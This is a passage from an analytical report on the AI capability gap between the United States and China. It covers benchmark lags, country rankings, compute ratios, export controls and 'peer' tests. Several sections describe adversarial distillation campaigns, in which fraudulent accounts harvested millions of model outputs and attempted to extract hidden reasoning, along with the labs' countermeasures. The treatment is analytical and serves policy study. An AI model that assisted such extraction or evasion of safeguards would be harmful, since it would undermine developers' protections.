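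In the same analysis, Recorded Future estimated that Chinese models were three to six months behind and said the lag was shortening. That December, Epoch AI measured a lag of about eight months. The two estimates are only roughly comparable because Recorded Future relied on Arena-style ratings, which tend to show smaller gaps. Still, the gap had not obviously shrunk, even though China's funding and patents had grown.

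Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool ranks 36 countries by a single score out of 100. Its 2024 edition combined 42 indicators, including journal papers, private investment and the number of AI laws passed, according to Campus Technology's *United States Leads in Stanford HAI Global AI Ranking* (2024). The later edition uses data up to 2024, and Infobae's *Cuáles son los 36 países que están liderando el desarrollo* (2026) lists its results. The table shows the ranks of eight countries in both editions.

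| Country | 2024 edition | Later version | Score in the later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 78.60 |
| China | 2 | 2 | 36.95 |
| India | 4 | 3 | 21.59 |
| South Korea | 7 | 4 | 17.24 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 5 | 16.64 |
| United Arab Emirates | 5 | 8 | between 12.74 and 16.64 |
| Japan | 9 | 9 | between 12.74 and 16.64 |
| France | 6 | 13 | between 12.74 and 16.64 |

Brazil, in 16th place, scored 12.74. Only nine points separate it from India in third, so a small change in the data or the weights can move a country many places. Such a change moved France from sixth to 13th, though its AI research probably didn't get that much worse in a year or so.

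Stanford HAI lets users change the weights in its country ranking, which is sensible because the default weights don't suit any single question. The score includes public opinion, which was one of South Korea's two strongest areas. Favourable public opinion may help a country use AI, but it doesn't show that the country can train models. The ranking gets the first two countries right but is a poor guide to the distance between them. China's score is less than half of America's, though its best models were about half a year behind.

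### The best models from other countries

France had the strongest tested model from outside the United States and China in October 2026. Mistral's Large 4 has about a trillion parameters and scored 38 on version 4.3.2 of the Artificial Analysis index, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. Five Chinese models scored higher, from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 39 to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 46. Xiaomi's model is about the same size as Large 4 and cost $0.13 per task, compared with $1.13 for Large 4 at its normal price. On version 5 of the index, which Artificial Analysis introduced that month, Large 4 scored 25 and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58.

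Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said Large 4 was better than Chinese models in some areas, including cyber skills. It scored 82% on one Artificial Analysis cyber test, and Xiaomi's model scored 79%. Mistral claimed the highest score of any model on that test, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 0% and 1% because they declined some of the tasks, so the claim is weaker evidence of cyber skill than it seems. On the three cyber tests together, Large 4 scored 50, the same as GLM-5.3-Flash, a much smaller Chinese model, and six points below Xiaomi's model.

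These scores give only a range for France's lag. Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, scored slightly above Kimi K3 in July, and K3 scored six points above Large 4. American models had therefore passed Large 4's level almost four months before Large 4 came out, if not earlier. The upper limit comes from DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose August update scored two points below Large 4. CAISI had judged the original V4 Pro to be about as good as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, about 14 months before Large 4. France was therefore probably between four and 14 months behind the United States. The range is wide because it combines two scales, and a better estimate would need scores for older American models on the same version of the index. France was also at least two and a half months behind China, counting from K3's announcement.

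On 26 August, Artificial Analysis called South Korea a "solid third", and Kim (2026), a reporter for the Korean news outlet Edaily, wrote that the start-ups Motif Technologies and Upstage had the strongest models from outside the two leading countries. Money Today's *A "Dokpa-mo" Effect?* (2026) includes the accompanying chart, which compares countries by their open-weight models. "Dokpa-mo" is the Korean nickname for a government programme to develop the country's own large models. Third place in August is too little evidence to tell whether the programme is responsible.

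Two months later, Mistral's model was ahead. South Korea may still have more strong companies than France, since two of its start-ups were near the top of the August ranking. Comparing only each country's best model can't show this.

Artificial Analysis ranked Large 4 above every other model it had tested from outside the United States and China. Models from the United Arab Emirates, Japan and the remaining countries therefore scored no higher than 38, so those countries were also at least four months behind the American frontier. Their lags could be much longer. For instance, the Emirates' Falcon-180B came out six months after GPT-4 and still scored about 14 points lower on Epoch AI's index.

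A country's use of AI can differ widely from its ability to build it. The United Arab Emirates ranked first in the world for AI adoption in late 2025, at 64%, according to Microsoft figures that Infobae quotes, but it would rank below France on tested models.

### Which country does a group belong to?

Britain's position depends almost entirely on whether Google DeepMind counts as British, and Epoch AI has classified it differently in different editions of its data. Stanford HAI counts DeepMind's work under Google when it counts models by organisation. Google had 12 notable models in 2025 and Britain had one, so the British total seems to exclude most of DeepMind's models.

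Stanford HAI says it assigns a model to a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution based there. Applied strictly, this rule would credit both Britain and the United States with any Google model that had a co-author at a British institution. If all 12 Google models had such a co-author, Britain would have up to 13 notable models and replace South Korea in third place.

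The effect on test scores is even larger. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the Artificial Analysis index in November 2026 until Claude Fable 5.2 passed it. If DeepMind counted as British, Britain would have briefly led the world and then come second, with China third. The table shows which country ranks third under each of eight rules.

| Rule | Country in third place |
|---|---|
| Stanford's country ranking, 2024 edition | United Kingdom |
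| Stanford's country ranking, later version | India |
| AI publications, 2024 | United States |
| Notable models, 2025 | South Korea |
| Data centres, 2025 | United Kingdom |
| Artificial Analysis, open-weight models, August 2026 | South Korea |
| Artificial Analysis, best model, October 2026 | France |
| Artificial Analysis, best model, late November 2026, with DeepMind as British | China |

Stanford HAI counts Hong Kong separately from mainland China. In 2024, Hong Kong contributed to 15 of the 100 most-cited papers, while China had 41 and the United States 46. Some of the 15 probably also had mainland authors, so adding Hong Kong's total to China's would count those papers twice. But if at least six did not, China and Hong Kong together would have had more of the most-cited papers than the United States.

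Companies may use chips located in another country. Some Chinese companies train models in data centres outside China, where they can rent chips that American rules stop them from importing. If a Chinese company rents 10,000 chips from an American cloud provider in Malaysia, the chips count as Malaysian by location, American by owner and Chinese by user. The user's nationality matters most for predicting the next Chinese model, but location and ownership matter more for judging whether China can train models without relying on other countries, because another government could cut off its access to the chips.

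Epoch AI's current table avoids some of these problems by recording the "Country (of organization)" for each model. This rule is clear and suits a comparison of companies, but it ignores where the researchers come from. If more than a third of the top AI researchers in the United States are of Chinese origin, American models are partly the work of people whom a count by origin would assign to China. Stanford HAI's talent data can't be used to compare the two countries' researchers, because it counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States but has no equivalent count for China.

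Researchers also take what they know with them when they change jobs. Yao Shunyu worked at OpenAI before he became Tencent's chief AI scientist. A count of researchers by workplace would show his move as one fewer in the United States and one more in China, which probably understates its effect on Tencent.

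## How much of a follower's pace depends on the leader?

Hiring a researcher like Yao Shunyu is one of several ways a follower can gain from the leader's work. With enough such gains, a follower can stay a few months behind for years without ever being able to lead. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares Chinese companies to a water-skier, who may at times go faster than the speedboat but never overtakes it.

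A measured lag can't show whether the comparison is fair, because a follower can get the same scores by copying as by working independently until the leader stops or cuts it off. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) made a similar point about chips. It expected Chinese models to match American ones that year, but argued that the United States would keep its advantage because it owned far more chips, and better ones. The forecast was wrong, but the distinction between a country's models and the resources it has to build them still holds.

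### The routes

Fast following means benefiting in any way from the leader's earlier work. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes it as a deliberate Chinese plan. Under this plan, China would accept a lag in models for about ten years, until its chip industry catches up, and meanwhile put AI into factories and robots faster than the United States. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind someone else.

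| Route | What it spares the follower | What could close it |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Experiments that fail | Leaders publishing less |
| A known target | The risk of backing the wrong idea | Nothing, once the leader has released its model |
| Cheaper data and training environments | The high price of new material | Exclusive deals between leaders and data sellers |
| Hired staff | Years of trial and error | Higher pay at the leading companies |
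| Distillation | Much of the compute and expert labour behind good answers | Hidden reasoning and blocked accounts |
| Rented or smuggled chips | The wait for a domestic chip industry | Export controls |

A leader's product can determine what a follower works on. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that a person familiar with DeepSeek thought the company would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. DeepSeek had also considered nuclear fusion and air taxis.

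Training environments are practice tasks with automatic checks, which developers use for reinforcement learning. The leading companies pay a premium for the newest ones, which sellers often offer more widely and far more cheaply some months later. In a ChinaTalk thought experiment, one of two identical laboratories waits and pays a tenth of the price, gets the same training results, and can spend the savings on something else.

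80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* projects that American chips will supply about two-thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. Chinese companies get access to these chips through purchases, smuggling and renting. In 2026, they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fell just under the export limits. One smuggling network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million of chips. Renting is the largest channel, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

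Renting chips makes a follower depend on the leader's suppliers, not on its models. If American laboratories stopped improving their models, followers would soon have nothing new to distill, but their rented chips would work as well as before.

### From compute to months

According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an innovation policy nonprofit, estimates that distillation shortens China's lag by about 6.5 months. In IFP's estimate, the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capability has risen with compute in the past, IFP calculates that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months without distillation.

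These figures fit a simple rule in which every doubling of compute is worth the same number of months. Sixteen times the compute is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 13 / 4 = 3.25 months. Recovering 6.5 months is then worth two doublings, which agrees with the description in 80,000 Hours that distillation is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. In symbols,

lag = 3.25 × log₂(R / D),

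where R is the leader's compute divided by the follower's, and D is the factor by which distillation stretches the follower's compute. With R = 16 and D = 4, the lag is 6.5 months, close to the measured one.

The answer depends heavily on R. ChinaTalk applies the figure of 16 to leading laboratories, while 80,000 Hours applies it to the two countries. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the US share of the world's high-end AI compute at about 74% and China's at 14%, a ratio of only 5.3. The table applies the same 3.25 months per doubling to three ratios and subtracts Epoch AI's average measured lag of seven months from each result.

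| Compute ratio | What it compares | Lead from compute alone (months) | Left for following to explain (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | National shares of high-end compute | 7.8 | 0.8 |
| 10 | Epoch AI's round figure for leading companies and poorer rivals | 10.8 | 3.8 |
| 16 | IFP's figure for leading laboratories | 13.0 | 6.0 |

If the estimate uses the ratio of the two countries' computing power, following the leader explains almost none of the follower's pace. The ratio between individual laboratories is the better choice because each laboratory can train only on its own chips, but it is harder to measure.

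IFP calibrated its estimate of distillation's effect using DeepSeek's experiments with R1, in which smaller models learned by imitating R1's answers. These are among the few published experiments of this kind, but they differ from what American companies accuse Chinese ones of doing. DeepSeek had R1's complete reasoning, whereas American companies hide most of their models' reasoning. The models DeepSeek trained were also smaller than R1 and came close to it on only some tests. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 94.3% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with R1's 97.3%, but 62.1% on GPQA, compared with 71.5%.

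Epoch AI used the same experiments and found that the saving varied widely by test. On GPQA, distillation was equivalent to using several times as much pre-training compute, and on the mathematics problems it was equivalent to using hundreds of times as much or more. Over a broad set of skills, Epoch AI thinks a "several-fold" saving is possible, which is consistent with IFP's fourfold estimate. The two estimates share some of their evidence, though, so their agreement is only modest support. If the true factor were two, distillation would be worth 3.25 months, and if it were eight, almost ten.

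Other estimates cover a similar range. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks the Chinese lag, which Hindustan Times puts at three to six months, could almost double without distillation. Distillation would then be shortening the lag by somewhat less than three to six months. The AI Futures Project expects a fivefold difference in compute to produce a lag of three to six months, while IFP's rate would give 7.5 months before accounting for distillation. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years, which is longer than IFP's rate implies.

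ChinaTalk suggests that following saves slightly more than 6.5 months in total, because distillation is only one of the routes. It also suggests that the true American lead is about two months longer than the public one, since American companies hold models back. Both claims are hard to reconcile with IFP's starting point, that compute alone explains a lag of 13 months. If the true lag is nine months, all the routes together have recovered only four months, which is less than ChinaTalk's figure.

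The Institute for Progress (IFP) argues for export controls, so its estimate supports a policy it already favours. Its *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* has a section of recommendations headed "Extend the US AI lead", which begins with a proposal for Congress and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that runs American export controls. Export controls don't account for the whole difference in compute. In written testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan also blamed limited capital, particularly at Chinese start-ups.

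### What American companies claim

Anthropic has made the largest accusations of distillation. In February 2026, it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of 28.8 million more, according to Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* (2026). Anthropic's September report put the total at 151 million in three months for Alibaba, and at more than 180 million in five months for five Chinese companies.

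OpenAI's figures are much smaller. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes 16,000 attempts by more than 4,000 users to extract hidden reasoning in July. OpenAI said people associated with Moonshot were at the core of the campaign, but did not say how many of the users were among them. It said the attempts did not necessarily succeed. In November it reported acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and also attributed some of the attempts to DeepSeek.

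Three US agencies supported the companies in September, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and thought the Chinese government probably knew. They also objected to DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation.

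Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance, and told the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily that the gains came from its own changes to the model's architecture. China's commerce ministry also denied the accusations and said the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. Moonshot's denial doesn't rule out distillation, since a company could collect millions of Claude's answers and still get most of its progress from a better architecture.

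Outsiders can't check Anthropic's counts, and the company has a commercial interest in stopping cheaper rivals, but some evidence comes from other sources. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026) reports that Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and concluded that Chinese models learn from the answers of ChatGPT and other American models. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models, which suggests that some of its staff were at least tempted to do so. AI Under Heaven reports that he expected distillation to keep narrowing the gap without putting ByteDance ahead.

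### Does distillation matter that much?

Nathan Lambert, the American researcher who writes Interconnects, accepts that distillation happens but doubts that it is crucial. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. He estimates that the other two companies obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. However, a teacher's outputs sometimes make a student worse, and working out how to use them is itself a research problem.

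His main argument is that distillation can't replace reinforcement learning, in which a model must learn from its own attempts. Producing those attempts takes most of the compute, and another company's model can't produce them for the student. A follower therefore still needs chips, good practice tasks and engineers who can run the training. Distilled answers mostly help at the start, when a model solves too few problems to learn from its successes, and DeepSeek showed with R1-Zero that a strong base model can start without them. Chinese companies could also pay experts to write worked solutions, as American companies do, although this costs more than questioning Claude.

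Lambert was writing in February, before Anthropic's total grew more than tenfold. If the 180 million exchanges in the September report averaged 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, as he assumed, they contained 1.8 to 4.5 trillion tokens. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The Chinese companies probably didn't train on all of the exchanges, since some had other purposes. For example, according to Anthropic, Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in one ten-day period.

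OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an experiment on what a student model gains from a teacher's hidden reasoning. One copy of the student learned from the teacher's exact reasoning, while another saw only what an ordinary user sees, including a summary of the reasoning. According to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the student with the exact reasoning usually did better on cyber tasks after the initial training. After further training, it did better only when both students could use the most compute that OpenAI tried, and it did worse with less compute.

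OpenAI concluded that protecting the reasoning may limit the spread of cyber skills. The result also supports Lambert, because most of the advantage disappeared once the students had practised. But both students had a strong teacher, so the experiment doesn't show how a student would do with no teacher.

Distillation probably saves Chinese companies some months. IFP's estimate of 6.5 months is plausible, but the evidence doesn't rule out a figure half as large.

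### What American laboratories took from China

Methods have also passed from follower to leader. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses what a model stores about the text it has already read, so the model needs less memory to run. DeepSeek published the technique, as it did GRPO, so anyone could use it. ChinaTalk accepts that Chinese efficiency gains also benefit American laboratories, though it thinks American innovations far outnumber them.

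The leading American companies don't publish their designs, so it is hard to tell how much they have adopted. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, is a clearer case. It used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its model Inkling, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. The American investment firm Sequoia Capital points out in *America's Open-Model Paradox* that Thinking Machines could do this legally, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid the same use of their models' outputs. Sequoia also argues that distillation doesn't explain the whole Chinese lead in open models, and credits good researchers and strong pre-training as well.

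### The test of late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, American companies and the US government tried to close two of the routes at almost the same time.

Anthropic and OpenAI made it harder to distill their models. In OpenAI's own test, automated attackers recovered reasoning from an earlier request in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November. Anthropic said early evidence showed that distillers collected 90% to 99% less data. The new measures may cost Anthropic 5% to 7% of its revenue, and it expects attackers to find ways around them.

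The September total works out to about 36 million exchanges a month, so even a 90% cut would leave 3.6 million a month, more than Anthropic had attributed to Moonshot in its entire February report. Hidden reasoning also protects some skills better than others. When Claude writes software, the customer sees the code and most of the steps Claude takes, and can check the result by running tests, so ChinaTalk expects coding to stay exposed. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distill.

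Washington then restricted rented chips with a rule that took effect on 19 November. It requires licences for Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centres outside the United States, above a threshold of roughly 750 Nvidia H100s. Operators that already provided such services have 90 days to obtain licences. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, 750 chips would need about 127 days to pre-train a model like DeepSeek-V3, and much longer for anything near the current frontier. Without a licence, a Chinese company could still rent enough chips for experiments, but hardly enough to train a new flagship model.

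A week or so later, Reuters reported delays at two Chinese companies (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. It missed the date partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to one of Reuters' sources, and the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expected the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas compute, in which case Kimi K4 could arrive around the middle of 2027.

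The report is good evidence that both companies were worried, but weaker evidence of how much they depend on American models. It relies on anonymous sources, and Moonshot's estimate assumes a complete loss of overseas chips. Moonshot was already looking for chips in Europe and had turned to distilling models from Google and Meta, one source said. Z.ai's missed date probably has little to do with the chip rule, which had been in force for only days. Large models also run late for other reasons. In August 2025, DeepSeek delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). That failure suggests Moonshot can't easily replace rented Nvidia chips with Chinese ones.

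The lag can't yet show how much a follower's pace depends on the leader. It grew from 64 to 93 days between early November and early December, but only because no Chinese model stronger than Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared in those 29 days.

A lag also takes time to grow. If the follower improves at a fraction s of the leader's pace, the lag grows by 1 − s months every month. Suppose IFP is right and Chinese companies lost every benefit of distillation in November. If they then improved at half the American pace, the lag would take 13 months to double from 6.5 months to 13. Even if they made no progress, doubling would take 6.5 months, so the full effect couldn't appear before June 2027.

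Kimi K4 should give better evidence. If it comes out in mid-2027 and matches American models from the end of 2026, the lag will have stayed the same despite both measures. If it only matches models from the summer of 2026, Moonshot will have lost about as much ground as IFP's estimate implies. The comparison would need several indexes, and it would be misleading if American companies began waiting longer to release their models.

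Even a longer lag wouldn't show whether the chip rule or the new safeguards had caused it, because the two came within weeks of each other. Comparing companies could help. ByteDance has banned distillation from outside models but runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, so the chip rule could hurt it while the new safeguards should not. If ByteDance kept its chips and kept pace while Moonshot fell behind, the loss of distillation would be the likelier cause. Comparing skills could also help, because hidden reasoning should hurt a follower more in mathematics than in coding, while a shortage of chips should hurt it in both.

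### If the leader slowed down

How much followers depend on the leader also matters to Americans who want to slow their own companies. Qian quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that democracies can't slow down by more than their lead without being overtaken. This is right if Chinese companies would keep the same pace when American ones slowed.

ChinaTalk argues that they wouldn't, because delayed American releases would also give them less to learn from. Limiting American companies' compute would shrink their lead, but by less than people might expect. By the rule of 3.25 months per doubling, halving their compute would eventually shorten the lead by about three months.

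The case that a follower's pace depends on the leader is stronger for a delay than for a long pause. Chinese companies could keep improving their models through reinforcement learning on their own chips, and they would still have every published method. If the leader stopped, a follower that learns from it would slow down but not necessarily stop.

### Spillovers in both directions

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI considers what a company could do about a rival with ten times its compute. The company could invent better methods, copy the rival's, or train on the outputs of the rival's models. Each would let it get more from its compute, but the tenfold gap would shrink only if the company gained more than the rival did.

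Inventing better methods is the only one of the three that gives the follower a real chance to overtake the leader. A shortage of chips can push a company to find savings that richer rivals neglect. But the leader can run more experiments and pay more for talent, and some inventions, such as the Transformer (the design behind modern language models), help more at larger scale. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect followers to invent faster than leaders.

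Copying methods helps the follower less than it may seem, because the leader can copy too. American companies can read DeepSeek's papers and study its weights, while DeepSeek can't do the same with theirs. Researchers also move in both directions, with some leaving OpenAI for smaller companies and many others leaving universities for companies like OpenAI.

Distillation helps followers more than the leader, since the leader has no stronger outside model to learn from. For this reason, Epoch AI considers it the most convincing, though incomplete, explanation of how companies with little compute keep up.

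A follower in this position would tend to keep roughly the same lag. If its compute disadvantage and its gains from distillation stay constant, so does the lag in the formula above, however fast the two sides improve. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the compute gap hasn't changed much and that this is why the capability gap hasn't either. It also notes that the leading companies can run more copies of the best models to speed up their own research, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same.

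## What separates a peer from a near-peer in AI?

A peer has to match the leader in every area of AI and keep doing so with its own resources. Testing this requires deciding how close a match must be and whose chips and data count as a country's own. Most people who call China a peer or a near-peer in AI don't make these decisions first, so two of them can agree on every score and still disagree about which label applies.

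### The words in official assessments

In March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to advise on AI policy, called China "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications" in its *Chair and Vice Chair Letter*. Eric Schmidt, who chaired the commission (The Washington Times, 2021), and Graham Allison had already called China a full-spectrum peer competitor, so the commission's description was partly Schmidt's own judgement. Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021) listed payment technology and facial recognition as areas where China was ahead, neither of which requires the most capable models.

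In 2026, American intelligence officials used a vaguer term, calling China "the most capable competitor" to the United States in AI, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). They cited China's talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships, and how quickly it puts AI to use. All but the last are resources rather than results, and Qian argues that talent and data would do little to help China catch up at the frontier. The officials may have had no reason to rank China more exactly, because the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) mainly covers threats over the coming year, which is too short a period to show whether a rival can keep pace.

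The Pentagon wrote in its December 2025 report to Congress that China's progress on language models in 2024 had "narrowed the performance gap" with the leading American ones, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025). This was true of 2024, but by the time the report came out, the lag Epoch AI measured was above its average again. Neither "peer" nor "near-peer" appears in the passages the two news outlets quote.

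JPMorganChase still uses "peer", describing the United States and China as "increasingly operating as peer competitors" in a passage about economic and military advantage. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) places several organisations from each country "near the edge of AI capabilities" without calling them peers. Neither source gives a rule that others could use to check its description.

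### Five tests

The table lists five tests that outsiders could apply. They combine evidence on lags, skills and dependence, and no source lists them together. Others could reasonably choose different thresholds.

| Test | What would pass | What would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Lag | Trailing by less than the leader's usual interval between major releases | Always being at least one release behind |
| Firsts | Achieving new results that leading groups elsewhere then reproduce | Mostly reproducing other groups' results |
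| Breadth | Passing the lag test in every major field, including on held-out benchmarks | Matching the leader in some fields and trailing far behind in others |
| Independence | Keeping the same lag after losing access to the leader's models and chips | Falling further behind after losing them |
| Scale | Having enough compute to run the best models about as widely as the leader does | Being able to train a strong model but not to serve it to most customers |

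The leader's release interval is a natural threshold for the follower's lag. Suppose the leader releases a better model every I months and the follower matches each one L months after its release. If L is smaller than I, the two are level for I − L months of every cycle. If L is larger, the leader always releases its next model before the follower matches the previous one.

### How China does on the tests

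A comparison based on lag depends on which interval between advances counts as usual. Between December 2025 and April 2026, the American frontier on Epoch AI's index moved up every four to eight weeks, as several companies took turns leading. Individual companies advanced more slowly. Anthropic took 84 days to go from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, and OpenAI took about a year to go from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

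A lag of about three months seems the fairest threshold for a peer. The four-to-eight-week interval between American releases is a less suitable threshold because it would shrink if more American companies joined the race, even if none of them improved faster, and because companies decide when a model deserves a new version number. On the broad measures of 2026, Chinese models were four to eight months behind, so China would count as a peer only if the threshold were about a year.

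Kimi K3.1 Pro was a partial exception. It passed on the Progress Index when Moonshot published its weights, trailing by 64 days, but narrowly failed on 3 December, trailing by 93 days. A strong release can lose its position quickly. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

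Chinese groups have more often been first with new methods than with new capabilities. DeepSeek published the training method GRPO and a memory-saving attention design, and a Berkeley group reproduced the behaviour of DeepSeek's R1-Zero in small models. Chris McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks Chinese companies are largely keeping up in efficient design.

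He makes the point in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), a set of short assessments by three of the Council's fellows.

But no Chinese group was first to a capability on the scale of GPT-3 or o1. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, told the January conference in Beijing that Chinese researchers were "experts at optimising within existing frameworks" but still lacked "a risk-taking spirit to define the next paradigm", eWeek reported. China therefore passes the test only if new methods count as well as new capabilities. The public record also makes China look slightly stronger than it is, because the leading American companies have mostly stopped publishing their methods.

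China clearly fails the test of breadth, although in July 2026 it was ahead in web design and close in coding. Kimi K3 completed none of the hardest cyber tasks, while the leading American models completed about half. K3 was also more than seven months behind on FrontierMath, so China would fail even if the test left out cyber skills. It would pass only if the test counted little besides coding, office work and design. By this standard, the 2021 commission's phrase "an AI peer in many areas" describes a near-peer.

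A rival passes the independence test if it doesn't depend on supplies the leader could cut off. The test doesn't require complete self-sufficiency, because no country would pass. American companies design the leading chips, but a Taiwanese company makes most of them, using Dutch machines.

China depends on American-designed chips. US officials say DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia chips, and McGuire notes that the V4 technical report doesn't name the training chips, although the V3 report did. *China's Military AI Wish List*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes evidence that China's armed forces are seeking American-designed chips and using Chinese language models trained on such chips. Huawei is unlikely to replace that supply soon. One analysis puts its total output of compute at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames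 AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. Anthropic cited that analysis while arguing for tighter chip controls, so it had a reason to choose a low figure, but even a figure several times higher would leave China far short of Nvidia's output.

Dependence on American models is harder to judge, and the measures that American companies took against distillation in late 2026 haven't had time to show an effect. China's result on this half of the test depends on which estimate of the compute gap is right. The Institute for Progress estimates that leading American laboratories have 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones. At 3.25 months per doubling, that would produce a lead of 13 months. Epoch AI's average measured lag is only seven months, which leaves about six months of catching up for distillation and other borrowing to explain. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford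 to Pace the Frontier?*, puts a leading American laboratory's advantage over a Chinese counterpart at only about 3.5 times, which would produce a lead of 5.9 months at the same rate. That is shorter than the measured lag, so there would be nothing left for borrowing to explain.

**Scale.** RAND put the American share of compute at 77% in 2025 and the Chinese share at 12%, a ratio of more than six to one. Parrack puts the 2026 ratio at nine to one. China meets this criterion only if less than a sixth of the leader's compute counts as comparable.

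A shortage of chips restricts the use of a model more than its training. RAND compares compute to factory equipment, since a company with few production lines can still make one excellent product but can't make many. When DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, it admitted it lacked the chips to serve the model to most customers. Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said daily demand took up the vast majority of his company's compute and left little for long-term research.

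Parrack shows how the ratio of US to Chinese compute grows after subtracting what each country uses for research. If China has one unit of compute, the United States has nine, and each uses half a unit for research, China has 0.5 units left to run models and the United States has 8.5, or 17 times as much. Chinese models might need less compute for each task, which would reduce the US advantage. Their low prices are weak evidence of this, because McGuire suspects that government subsidies and distillation help keep them low.

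### France, for comparison

France's best model, Mistral Large 4, was probably four to 14 months behind the American frontier when it came out, so it fails the three-month test even at the short end. It also fails on breadth, since it scored below Xiaomi's model overall and on cyber skills. France doesn't make leading AI chips, so Mistral depends on American designs too, although France, as an ally, is less likely to lose its supply. On scale, according to a Federal Reserve analysis, the United States and China together had 88% of the world's high-end AI compute, which left 12% for all other countries, so France can't have had more than a sixth of the American total.

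| Test | China | France | What would change China's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag | Fails | Fails | A threshold of about a year |
| Firsts | Passes on methods, fails on capabilities | No clear example | Deciding which of the two counts |
| Breadth | Fails | Fails | Counting little except coding, office work and design |
| Independence | Fails on chips, unclear on models | Fails on chips | Its lag holding steady without American chips or models |
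| Scale | Fails | Fails | Accepting a sixth of the leader's compute or less |

China is therefore not a peer by these tests, and the results are firmest on breadth, chips and scale. It is a near-peer by almost any definition, because it is less than a year behind overall and matches the United States in some fields. If a near-peer has to be within a year of the leader, France may or may not qualify, because estimates of its lag range from well under a year to just over one.

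### The case that China is already a peer

Allison and Schmidt based their claim on what China does with AI in business and national security, so they could accept every result above and still hold their conclusion. Their best argument is that power comes from using systems that are good enough for the job. A bank that needs to detect fraud, or an army that needs to sort satellite images, gains little from a model that is also better at research mathematics.

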